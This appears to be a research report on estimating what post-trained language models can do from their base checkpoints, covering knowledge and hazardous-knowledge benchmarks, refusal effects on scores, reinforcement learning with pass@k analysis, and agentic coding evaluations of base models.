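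The protocol is a more likely cause. A base model prompted with 25 example questions and short answers will nearly always write a short answer too, and some of its guesses will be right. A post-trained model may write "I don't know", or qualify its answer so heavily that the grader rejects it. That behaviour is often desirable in a product, but it lowers a score that counts only correct answers. Running both versions with the same 25 examples and counting the unanswered questions would separate these effects.

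DeepSeek also trained the finished models to work with most of their weights stored in 4-bit numbers. This saves memory, but the heavy rounding could in principle impair recall of rarely used facts. A comparison in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, suggests the damage is small. The model's 4-bit version scored 83.3% on MMLU-Pro against 83.7% for the original, and on GPQA the two were within 0.2 points. Neither test measures only recall, but rounding alone would be unlikely to cause a loss as large as V4-Pro's.

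Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had a similar fall on MMLU. Ettinger and colleagues measured its base version on each of MMLU's four subject groups, and the lowest score was 74.9%. The finished version scored 74.6% on the whole exam, which is below the base version's overall score however the groups are weighted. The two versions were tested with different test suites, which could explain some or all of the fall, for example if the finished model had to write out an answer while the base model only had to rank four letters.

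For a safety decision, the estimate of what a model can do should be at least the higher of its base and post-trained scores, even if post-training appears to have lowered the score. If the base model answered 55% of the questions correctly under some protocol, the developer has weights that can do so. A user with access to the finished weights may be able to recover the same answers with a better prompt or a little fine-tuning.

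### Hazardous knowledge

The knowledge tests that matter most for safety cover material that could help someone build a weapon. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the virology test excludes explicitly hazardous material and doesn't measure whether a model will help, whether an experiment would succeed or how much a user would benefit. Human experts scored 21.1% on the virology test's text-only questions. On a related test about human pathogens, Beam, the model described in the report, scored 61%, while experts scored 31%.

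A limited search found no model with both base and post-trained scores on WMDP or the Virology Capabilities Test. Some published safety evaluations leave out the base model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, for example, deliberately compares two other versions of GPT-4. Any correction for these tests therefore has to be estimated from the gap on ordinary knowledge benchmarks, and its size depends heavily on which benchmark is used. Troubleshooting a failed experiment, as the virology test requires, means connecting a symptom to several possible causes, which seems closer to GPQA than to SimpleQA. If so, a base model's score on the virology test could be well below what a reasoning version would reach.

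Scoring rules can widen the gap further. The figures for the pathogen test are exact-match scores, with no partial credit. Suppose a question lists five statements and a model must judge all of them correctly. If it judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently, it gets 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the questions right. If post-training raises the 80% to 90%, the score rises to 59%, so a 10-point gain on single statements becomes a 26-point gain on whole questions.

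Refusals work in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains a chemistry request that an early version answered and the launch version refused. The knowledge needn't have gone anywhere. Suppose that a finished model would answer a fraction *a* of the test correctly if it tried every question, but refuses a fraction *r*. If the refused questions are no easier or harder than the rest, and the grader marks refusals as wrong, then

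*measured score* = (1 − *r*) · *a*

A base model might score 50%, and its post-trained version might score 60% if it answered every question. If the post-trained version refuses a quarter of the questions, and those are as hard for it as the rest, it will score 45%, and a gain of 10 points will look like a loss of 5. When the refused questions may be unusually hard or easy, the model's score without refusals still has to lie between its measured score and its measured score plus the refusal rate *r*.

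Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters avoids most refusals because the model doesn't write a response, but it also prevents the model from reasoning. A better approach is to test a version of the model trained to be helpful without being trained to refuse, and to publish the refusal rate with the score.

Researchers could use open models to supply some of this missing evidence. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of base and post-trained models, uses three base models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training: OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Running one hazardous-knowledge test on the checkpoints from every stage, with the same prompts and a count of refusals, would show which stages change the score. These models are small, though, and might score too low on the virology test for the results to be informative.

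### A correction for recall

A small correction is a defensible central forecast for closed-book recall. With maximum reasoning, both V4 models ended a few points above their base scores on SimpleQA Verified, and the large difference between the two models remained. The forecast assumes that the checkpoint is tested with enough solved examples and that the finished model can use its full reasoning. Without reasoning, scores fell instead of rising.

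The same evidence is very thin support for an upper bound. By the counting that gave 1 in 11 for ten models, the chance that the next model's rise will exceed the larger of these two is up to one in three. Both models also come from one developer and one recipe.

The small correction fails for MMLU-Pro, GPQA and probably the virology test, because reasoning can add many points and adds different amounts to models with similar base scores. It also fails if the developer teaches new facts late, for instance by fine-tuning on specialist biology papers. It doesn't apply to a finished system that can look things up, because that system isn't limited to the facts the checkpoint remembers. V4-Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from 37.7% to 48.2% with web search and Python.

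## The gap on mathematics and coding after reinforcement learning

Some of the largest gaps between a base model and its post-trained version are on mathematics and coding. A computer can check the answer to a competition problem or run a program against tests, so developers can reward a model millions of times without paying anyone to read its work. In one well-documented case, this kind of reinforcement learning raised a base model's score on a mathematics competition by 62 points.

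Sampling the base model many times can help show whether reinforcement learning taught it to solve new problems or made its rare successes common.

### How the training works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a clean case. DeepSeek applied RL directly to its base model DeepSeek-V3, with no SFT first, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step had four parts:

1. DeepSeek took 16 solutions to each of 32 questions with checkable answers, all written by the model itself.
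2. A program rewarded each solution for a correct final answer, and also for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags.
3. The program compared each solution with the others for the same question. If solution *i* had reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage was *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation), taken over the 16 rewards.
4. The training algorithm changed the weights to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limited the size of each change and penalised the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

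The model wrote 8,192 solutions at a time, enough for 16 steps, and the updated model then wrote the next batch. If 4 of the 16 solutions to a question are correct and all 16 are properly formatted, each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update favours whatever the correct solutions have in common. The program checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches it through bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one.

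If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, the correctness reward doesn't distinguish between them. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 1.6%. RL therefore learns slowly, if at all, from problems the current model almost never solves.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, which comes to more than 5 million solutions. R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each problem several times and DeepSeek kept the most common answer, the score was 86.7%. The solutions also grew much longer during training, and the model more often checked its own work or tried another approach.

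Part of the 62-point gain may come from learning the answer format. The 15.6% score was measured at the start of the RL run, when the base model had to follow an unfamiliar template without solved examples, and it might have scored higher with a better prompt. The experiments with format rewards showed that RL can raise a mathematics score a lot just by teaching a model to present its answer properly. But format seems unlikely to account for most of a rise to 77.9% on problems this difficult.

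Later open runs had smaller gains. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DAPO-32B, trained from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, went from 43.0% to 61.3% on average across a set of mathematics benchmarks. The tests differ, so comparing this 18-point gain with the earlier 62-point gain doesn't show which recipe was better.

### Counting rare successes

An ordinary score doesn't show the difference between a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts and one it never solves. To measure this difference, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92% on that problem.

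Evaluators don't know *p*, so they sample *n* solutions, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the number *c* that pass. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to pick *k* solutions from the *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those picks contain no correct solution. The estimate is then

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If 2 of 8 solutions are correct and *k* = 4, 15 of the 70 possible picks contain only wrong solutions, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. If fewer than *k* solutions are wrong, every pick contains a correct one and the estimate is 1. The evaluator computes this estimate for each problem and averages over the benchmark.

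The formula is unbiased, meaning its estimates would average to the true value if the evaluator repeated the experiment many times. Putting the observed success rate of 2/8 into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ instead gives 0.68 in the example, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions at large *k*. The mathematics runs started from Qwen2.5 base models and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

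A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first problem 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. RL raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so the average score rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the RL version can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues saw this trade-off within a single run. As RL continued, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They also measured how likely the base model was to write the RL model's solutions, and found that it already tended to produce solutions of those kinds. That check covered only two AIME problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

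Wu and colleagues checked which individual questions each model could solve. They mainly studied ProRL, a recipe for prolonged RL on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Usually given thousands of attempts per question, the second version of ProRL and its starting model both solved the same 2,388 questions. ProRL solved another 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved at least once. Losses exceeded gains in all eight of the paper's overall model comparisons.

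The gains from RL are still real despite these results. On a hard graph-colouring task, the ProRL model solved 96% of the problems at the first attempt and its starting model solved 12%, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. A user who can't check 2,048 answers will find the RL model far more capable. A correction for the ordinary score has to include such gains, whether or not RL taught the model anything new.

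If a starting model solves more questions than its RL version when both get thousands of attempts at each question, its pass@k must also exceed the RL version's score with one attempt. In Wu and colleagues' overall comparisons, the starting model's pass@k would therefore have been an upper bound on the RL version's single-attempt score.

The bound can be very loose. Yue and colleagues trained models with six RL algorithms on olympiad-level problems and compared each model's ordinary score on held-out problems with the base model's pass@256. The RL models scored 42.6 to 43.9 points lower, so a developer who used pass@256 as the forecast would have overestimated all of them by that much. Overestimating is the safer error, but one this large would often make the forecast too inaccurate to inform a decision.

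The argument for the bound also fails when the recipe includes distillation, which is training on solutions written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every *k* they tested. Ordinary SFT can also expand the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues trained one base model by SFT and by RL on the same set of problems. On Minerva, the base model's pass@256 was 63.2%; it rose to 66.9% with SFT but fell to 55.2% with RL. Many finished models, including the full DeepSeek-R1, have had both SFT and RL, so sampling their base checkpoints can't establish an upper bound on their performance.

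### The case for new abilities

ProRL's developers claimed that long training takes a model beyond its starting point. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ProRL run as about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours, and reports that it uncovered solution strategies the base model didn't have.

Wu and colleagues' results partly support this claim, though four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on that paper. On three kinds of puzzle, including a different graph-colouring task, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 questions that only ProRL solved, 39 were outside mathematics. A model already trained on a huge amount of mathematics may have fewer new solutions left to find there than on an unfamiliar puzzle. Still, those 48 questions made up only 2% of the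 questions ProRL solved.

This comparison is also weak evidence about a raw base checkpoint, because ProRL started from a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. That model had already learned from a much stronger one, so RL had less to add. Wu and colleagues' results for a weaker model, OLMo-2-0425-1B, suggest that RL can change more of which questions a model solves. After RL, the model solved 83 mathematics questions that it hadn't solved before and failed 104 that it had. The newly solved questions were about 10% of those it solved after RL. But each model had only 256 attempts at each question, and a model that solves a question once in 256 attempts on average has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in any 256. Some of the apparent gains and losses could therefore be due to chance.

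Lucky guesses are a more serious problem for pass@k, since most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the answer within 1,024 attempts and would almost certainly find it within 8,192. Wu and colleagues measured a pass@8192 on AIME 2024 of 93.3% for ProRL's starting model and 83.3% for the first version of ProRL, a difference of three problems.

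Guessing could favour the starting model here. RL makes a model's answers less varied, which Wu and colleagues measured directly for ProRL. A model that gives hundreds of different answers is more likely to hit the right one by chance than a model that repeats the same mistake. The starting model may therefore have solved some of the problems that RL "lost" only by chance.

Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading solutions to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024 it had one for 5 of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the RL model had one for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain all the correct answers. But the samples are small, and they don't show how many of the successes at 8,192 attempts came from valid reasoning.

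Coding gives a better test than mathematics because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident, whereas a model can guess the answer to a mathematics problem. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in coding. However, their coding runs left out the earlier part of post-training. They started from instruction-tuned or distilled models, because RL straight from a base model tends to be unstable on code. The evidence that RL narrows a raw base model's reach is therefore weaker for coding than for mathematics, where the runs started from true base models.

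Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model at large *k*. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can when RL uses a curriculum, which means choosing or ordering the training problems deliberately. A plausible mechanism is that practice on easier problems raises the success rate on harder ones. If the rate on a hard problem rises from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 rises from 1.6% to 56%, and the model can start learning from a problem that gave it almost no signal before. Repeated over many levels of difficulty, this could take a model well beyond what sampling the checkpoint would reveal.

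The evidence so far favours the view that standard RL mostly makes models more reliable on problems the base model can already sometimes solve. I put less weight on the stronger claim that the base model sets a hard limit on what RL can achieve, because there are real exceptions and the longest runs have been tested least at large *k*.

### The coverage principle

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why a base model's rare successes matter. They study Best-of-N, which samples *N* responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-N does not change the model's weights, so it can only select from responses the model already produces.

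Let *q* be the model and let *p* be a source of good responses. For a random prompt *x* and a response *y* drawn from *p*, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[ *p*(*y* | *x*) / *q*(*y* | *x*) ≥ *N* ]

This is the share of good responses that the model is at least *N* times less likely to write than the good source is, so a lower value is better. Suppose the good source writes a particular proof half the time and the model writes it once in 1,000 attempts. The ratio is 500, so the model fails to cover this proof at *N* = 256 but covers it at *N* = 1,024.

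Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. With a number of samples proportional to *N*, the method falls short of the good source by an amount of the same order as Cov_N. If the model fails to cover a tenth of the good responses, only more samples or a better model can recover what is missing, not more careful selection.

The theorem doesn't establish that RL can only select behaviour to which the base model already gives enough probability, because Best-of-N samples from one fixed model, whereas RL changes the model and then samples again. Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary for RL methods like the one DeepSeek used, and that the minimal conditions are unclear.

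A second set of results explains how pre-training produces good coverage, but it relies on stronger assumptions. The main theorem assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the process that generated its training data. To connect this to a later task, Chen and colleagues also assume that the data contain successful responses at some minimum rate, and that the prompts in post-training resemble those in pre-training. If a developer removes most hazardous material from the training data, the minimum-rate assumption may not hold for the very abilities that a safety test measures.

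The theory also gives a reason not to rely on training loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. The loss depends on the average of log(*p*/*q*), while coverage depends on how often the ratio *p*/*q* is very large. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a small graph-reasoning task, the average kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the best loss wasn't the best one to sample from.

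Nobody can compute coverage directly for an ordinary pre-training run, because that would require the true probabilities behind the data. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints. For each checkpoint and each rival, the developer counts the held-out responses to which the rival assigns at least *N* times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is the lowest. This can help a developer choose a checkpoint, but it doesn't give the score it will reach after RL.

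### The gap grows with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues measured how the score rises as RL continues. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on mathematics problems held out from the training set. For a fixed starting model and fixed training data, the average pass rate *R* after compute *C* followed an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

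Here *R*₀ is the pass rate before RL and *A* is the ceiling the run approaches. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues estimated *B* at about 2 for their best recipe, ScaleRL. At that value, a run makes 10% of its total gain by a third of *C*ₘ and 90% by three times *C*ₘ.

A gap measured halfway up this curve will soon be out of date. Suppose a developer stops RL at *C*ₘ and measures a gain of 20 points. Running the same recipe on the same checkpoint with ten times the compute would give a gain of nearly 40 points. The checkpoint's score is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only that score could predict both gains.

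The ceiling also depends on the recipe. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer at higher precision raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs of ScaleRL differed by only about 0.02, so the increase is unlikely to be noise. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place, so we can't assume it would add the same benefit to any other recipe.

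Longer reasoning also raised the highest score that training could reach, although it slowed early training. In a related case, R1-Zero's score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length after 8,200 steps. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier scores would not have predicted the jump.

When the recipe is stable, fitting the curve to the first half of an RL run can give a good estimate of the final score. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and extended it to 100,000, and the later scores followed the prediction closely. They did the same for a larger Llama 4 model, which outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

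This is much less useful to someone who has only a pre-training checkpoint. The method requires scores from the RL run itself, and the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early scores make them unstable. Recipes that look better early on can end up behind, so a very short trial may be misleading. Khatri and colleagues leave the relationship between pre-training compute and RL gains to future work. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) continues the research on RL recipes by studying how best to scale the compute used for sampling.

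### Corrections fitted on older models

RL compute has grown so quickly that the gap between base and finished models from a few years ago may be a poor guide to the gap in the next model. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 4% as much compute on R1-Zero's RL as on its pre-training, and that RL compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that this shift changed how OpenAI built its main models. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though it says this estimate is rough and varies between benchmarks. It concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5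 with less total compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with two hypothetical models that would perform about equally well. One uses $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training, and the other uses $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the newer kind. The cheaper model's base checkpoint would score lower because it had a tenth of the pre-training. A correction fitted on models with the older post-training would therefore predict too low a score for the finished version of the cheaper model.

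The gap can also grow between releases of one model, as it did for OLMoE Instruct. Interconnects quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.7 and the version before it came from post-training.

However, newer base models see worked solutions during pre-training, which raises *R*₀. On an easy benchmark, where the finished score is already close to 100%, the gap could shrink even as RL improves. On a hard benchmark, the gap could grow, because a better starting point may help RL find its first successes sooner.

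A developer fitting a correction should at least record each past model's RL compute, its maximum solution length, and whether its recipe included distillation. Past pairs of base and post-trained scores can then inform a forecast for a model with a similar recipe. If the new model will get ten times as much RL as any model in the fit, the forecast is an extrapolation, and the correction's past errors give little idea of how wrong it could be.

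## Agentic tasks: why base checkpoints score near zero

A model can solve a mathematics problem by writing one good answer, but to fix a bug in a code repository it has to issue a long series of valid commands, and a few badly formed ones can ruin the session. Base checkpoints often score exactly zero on such tasks, even when their post-trained versions solve most of them. When several models all score zero, their scores contain very little information that a correction could use to estimate post-trained performance.

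### What the model has to do at each turn

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task includes a GitHub issue, a snapshot of the repository, and tests that check whether the model's change resolves the issue without breaking anything else (*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, 2026).

A minimal scaffold, such as the mini-SWE-agent described in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), gives the model only a bash command line. At each turn, the model reads the session so far and writes a command in a format the scaffold can recognise. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the session and prompts the model again. The model might list the files, search for a function, read and edit it, run a test that fails, edit again and submit.

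This is an unnatural task for a model that only continues text. In a log of a terminal session, a command is followed by its output, so a model that continues the log will tend to write the output too, when it has to stop and let the scaffold supply the real output. Singhal and colleagues add that pre-training data usually contains almost no agent sessions, and that developers typically pre-train on passages of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. A few source files can fill a passage that long.

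Yu and colleagues saw these failures when they had base models take over sessions that a stronger model had started. The prompt ended with a header announcing a tool call, but one checkpoint continued with prose 48% of the time, and in over half of those cases it invented a tool result or a message from the user. Adding an instruction to make one edit didn't solve the problem. In 79% of the remaining failures, the model repeated the instruction.

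Writing the first characters of the command for the model, so that prose would no longer fit, worked better. In a trial on eight sessions, this raised the share of turns with a readable command from 27% to 50%. Asking for a short plan before each command, which might help a post-trained model, lowered the share from 56% to 38%, because the plan gave the base model more text to continue. With a limit of 512 tokens per turn, 95% of outputs reached the limit in the middle of a command.

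### How small failures compound

If each turn is valid with probability *v*, the chance of *n* valid turns in a row is *v*ⁿ. Qin, Huang and colleagues measured the share of valid tool calls at two checkpoints from one training run and got 79.8% and 97.1%. At those rates, the earlier checkpoint would have about a 10% chance of ten valid turns in a row, and the later one about 74%. Over 30 turns, the chances would be 0.1% and 41%. A model whose turns are valid half the time would produce ten valid turns in a row about once in 1,000 sessions.

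A modest improvement in formatting can therefore raise an agentic score a lot, even if the model has learned nothing new about software.

The calculation assumes that turns are independent and that the model can't recover from an invalid one. Both assumptions tend to make the result too pessimistic. Many scaffolds return an error message and let the model try again. Errors also cluster within sessions. If a model got every call wrong in a fifth of its sessions and every call right in the rest, 80% of its calls would be valid, but 80% of its sessions would also be free of invalid calls.

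On the other hand, a valid command needn't be a useful one. The checkpoint with 97.1% valid calls solved only 10% of the tasks.

### Five zeros out of six

Yu and colleagues ran six base checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified, starting each session from the task statement alone.

| Base checkpoint | Base score (%) | Post-trained score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | 79.0 |
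| Nemotron Ultra | 0.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0 | 60.5 |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0 | 38.8 |

The five checkpoints that scored zero have post-trained scores from 38.8% to 80.6%. Any correction that uses only the raw score must give all five the same forecast. Forecasting their average post-trained score, 65.9%, would overestimate Nemotron Nano by 27 points. Using the highest score as an upper bound would be safer, but by the counting argument for past models, the next model would still have up to a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding it.

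The only score above zero is also misleading. It ranks Qwen's base model first, but Qwen's post-trained version came fourth of the six. Yu and colleagues think the base model is probably more familiar with agent-style text rather than better at coding.

Qwen gives some support for this in its description of the model, where it says that the special tokens that mark chat turns were already trained. It also lists a native context length of 262,144 tokens, but that is less likely to be the reason. According to Singhal and colleagues, NVIDIA extends its Nemotron models to a million tokens before SFT, and all three Nemotron checkpoints scored zero.

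Some "base" releases may also have had more than ordinary pre-training. One user asked Qwen on Hugging Face why the page for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B-Base calls it a pre-trained-only model but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". This could be a mistake on the page.

### Adapting the scaffold to the base model

Qin, Xi and colleagues wrote in the 2025 APTBench paper that most end-to-end agent benchmarks can't be used during pre-training. A year later, several of them, at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, found a way to use these benchmarks, called ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation). ASAP produced the 39.2% score for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in the first worked example of the gap. It changes the scaffold in three ways.

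1. The session is a plain-text document with no chat template or system prompt. The model writes its reasoning as ordinary notes under a heading, then puts a command between a pair of tags. Generation stops at the closing tag, so the model has no chance to invent the output.
2. Each session begins with three steps from another model's attempt at the same task. The base model continues from the fourth.
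3. The scaffold gives one hint for each of two common failures. If the model submits before editing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission and tells it to make an edit first. If the model keeps repeating a command, the scaffold tells it to try something else. When the same failure happens again, the session ends.

The hints never contain an edit or anything specific to the task. Qin, Huang and colleagues gave six base models eight attempts at each of the 500 tasks, in adapted versions of two widely used scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The table gives pass@1 and pass@8 as percentages, and the number of tasks each model solved in all eight attempts.

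| Base model | SWE-agent pass@1 | SWE-agent pass@8 | Solved all 8 times | OpenHands pass@1 | OpenHands pass@8 | Solved all 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 16 | 33.0 | 55.4 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 67 | 39.2 | 61.8 | 69 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 0 | 4.7 | 18.2 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 4 | 19.7 | 44.8 | 11 |
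| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 82 | 37.5 | 60.8 | 70 |

None of the models scored zero, and their scores were far enough apart to separate strong models from weak ones. The models ranked similarly with SWE-agent and OpenHands, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, but Qwen3.5-9B scored 11 points higher with OpenHands. With the same approach, scores ranged from 12.5% to 26.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and from 14.6% to 29.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, where a model searches documents to answer difficult questions.

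Without any post-training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could do some tasks reliably and others rarely or never. It solved 67 tasks in all eight attempts and never solved 44% of tasks. If its successes had all been luck, with the same 34.2% chance on every task, it would almost never have solved a task eight times out of eight, and it would have solved about 96% of tasks at least once.

The models also weren't looking up the answers online. Qin, Huang and colleagues found attempts to use the internet in 0.6% of 24,000 sessions. Even if every apparent attempt to find the official solution had succeeded, no model's score would have risen by more than 0.23 points.

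However, ASAP's results don't show that the method would raise the scores of the five checkpoints that got zero in Yu and colleagues' test. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the only model in both tests, and it already scored above zero. DeepSeek-V4-Pro might do well with ASAP, but it was not among the six models.

Even when a base model scores well above zero, its success rate with eight attempts per task (pass@8) isn't an upper bound on its post-trained score. Gemma's best pass@8 was 23.0%, while Yu and colleagues list its post-trained version at 52.0%. The post-trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also beat its base model's best pass@8, by 7 points. Far more attempts might produce a valid bound, but each attempt here is a whole session rather than a single answer.

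### How much the borrowed steps help

The opening steps are the most questionable part of ASAP, because a stronger model wrote them while working on the same task. They show the base model the format but may also lead it to the right part of the repository. Qin, Huang and colleagues tried different numbers of opening steps on 100 randomly chosen tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Opening steps | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B pass@1 (%) | MiMo-V2.5 pass@1 (%) |
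|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 | 27.7 | 32.0 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 42.0 |

Three borrowed steps added 9 points for Qwen and 14 for MiMo, roughly a quarter to a third of each score. The models scored the rest without any borrowed steps, which is good evidence that they were doing much of the work themselves.

It is harder to tell whether the extra points came from learning the format or from help with the task. Qin, Huang and colleagues checked that the opening steps didn't reveal the solution, and they stopped at three steps because some longer openings contained parts of the official fix. They also tried openings from a different model, and no score changed by more than 3 points. But a second strong model would probably look at the same files, so the swap doesn't rule out help with the task. Opening steps from an unrelated repository would be a better control, because they would teach the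 format without pointing to the right files.

The text format had a bigger effect than the opening steps. With three borrowed steps each time, Qwen scored 4.3% when the whole session was in JSON, a strict format for structured data. It scored 21.7% with Markdown, 27.0% with XML tags and 33.0% with ASAP's mixture of the two. MiMo scored 14.7% with JSON and 42.0% with the mixture. Many post-trained models make tool calls in JSON, so a scaffold designed for them could easily hide most of what a base model can do.

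### Two scores for the same weights

Yu and colleagues measured 20.2% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, while Qin, Huang and colleagues measured 34.2% and 39.2%. The opening steps probably explain much of the difference. Yu and colleagues gave the model no opening steps, and ASAP scored 24.0% without them. A score from 100 tasks has a standard error of around 3 or 4 points, so the difference between 20.2% and 24.0% could be due to chance. The opening steps then raise the score by 9 points, and switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands adds about 5 more.

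This reconciliation is rough because ASAP without opening steps still used the special text format and the hints. The close match could be partly a coincidence.

The finished model's score also varies. Qwen reports 69.2% for its post-trained release, but Qin, Huang and colleagues got 49.4% in the ordinary version of SWE-agent. Depending on which scores a developer subtracts, the gap for this model could be 15 points (34.2% to 49.4%) or 65 points (4.3% to 69.2%). A correction fitted to pairs of base and finished scores from different papers would mostly reflect differences like these.

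### What changes after post-training

ASAP also records what the model did, so it can show where sessions went wrong. Qin, Huang and colleagues compared two base models in ASAP with their post-trained versions in ordinary SWE-agent. The table gives percentages.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
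| Made a valid source edit | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicitly submitted | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Left no change to grade | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The base models already edited code and ran tests in most sessions. They were much worse at responding to a failed test and at finishing. Because the scaffolds differ, Qin, Huang and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive, and the differences can't be attributed to post-training alone.

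The base models solved more tasks than they explicitly submitted, so the grader must have accepted edits from sessions that ended in other ways. If it had required an explicit submission, Qwen's base model couldn't have scored above 20.6%, and the apparent gap would have been much larger.

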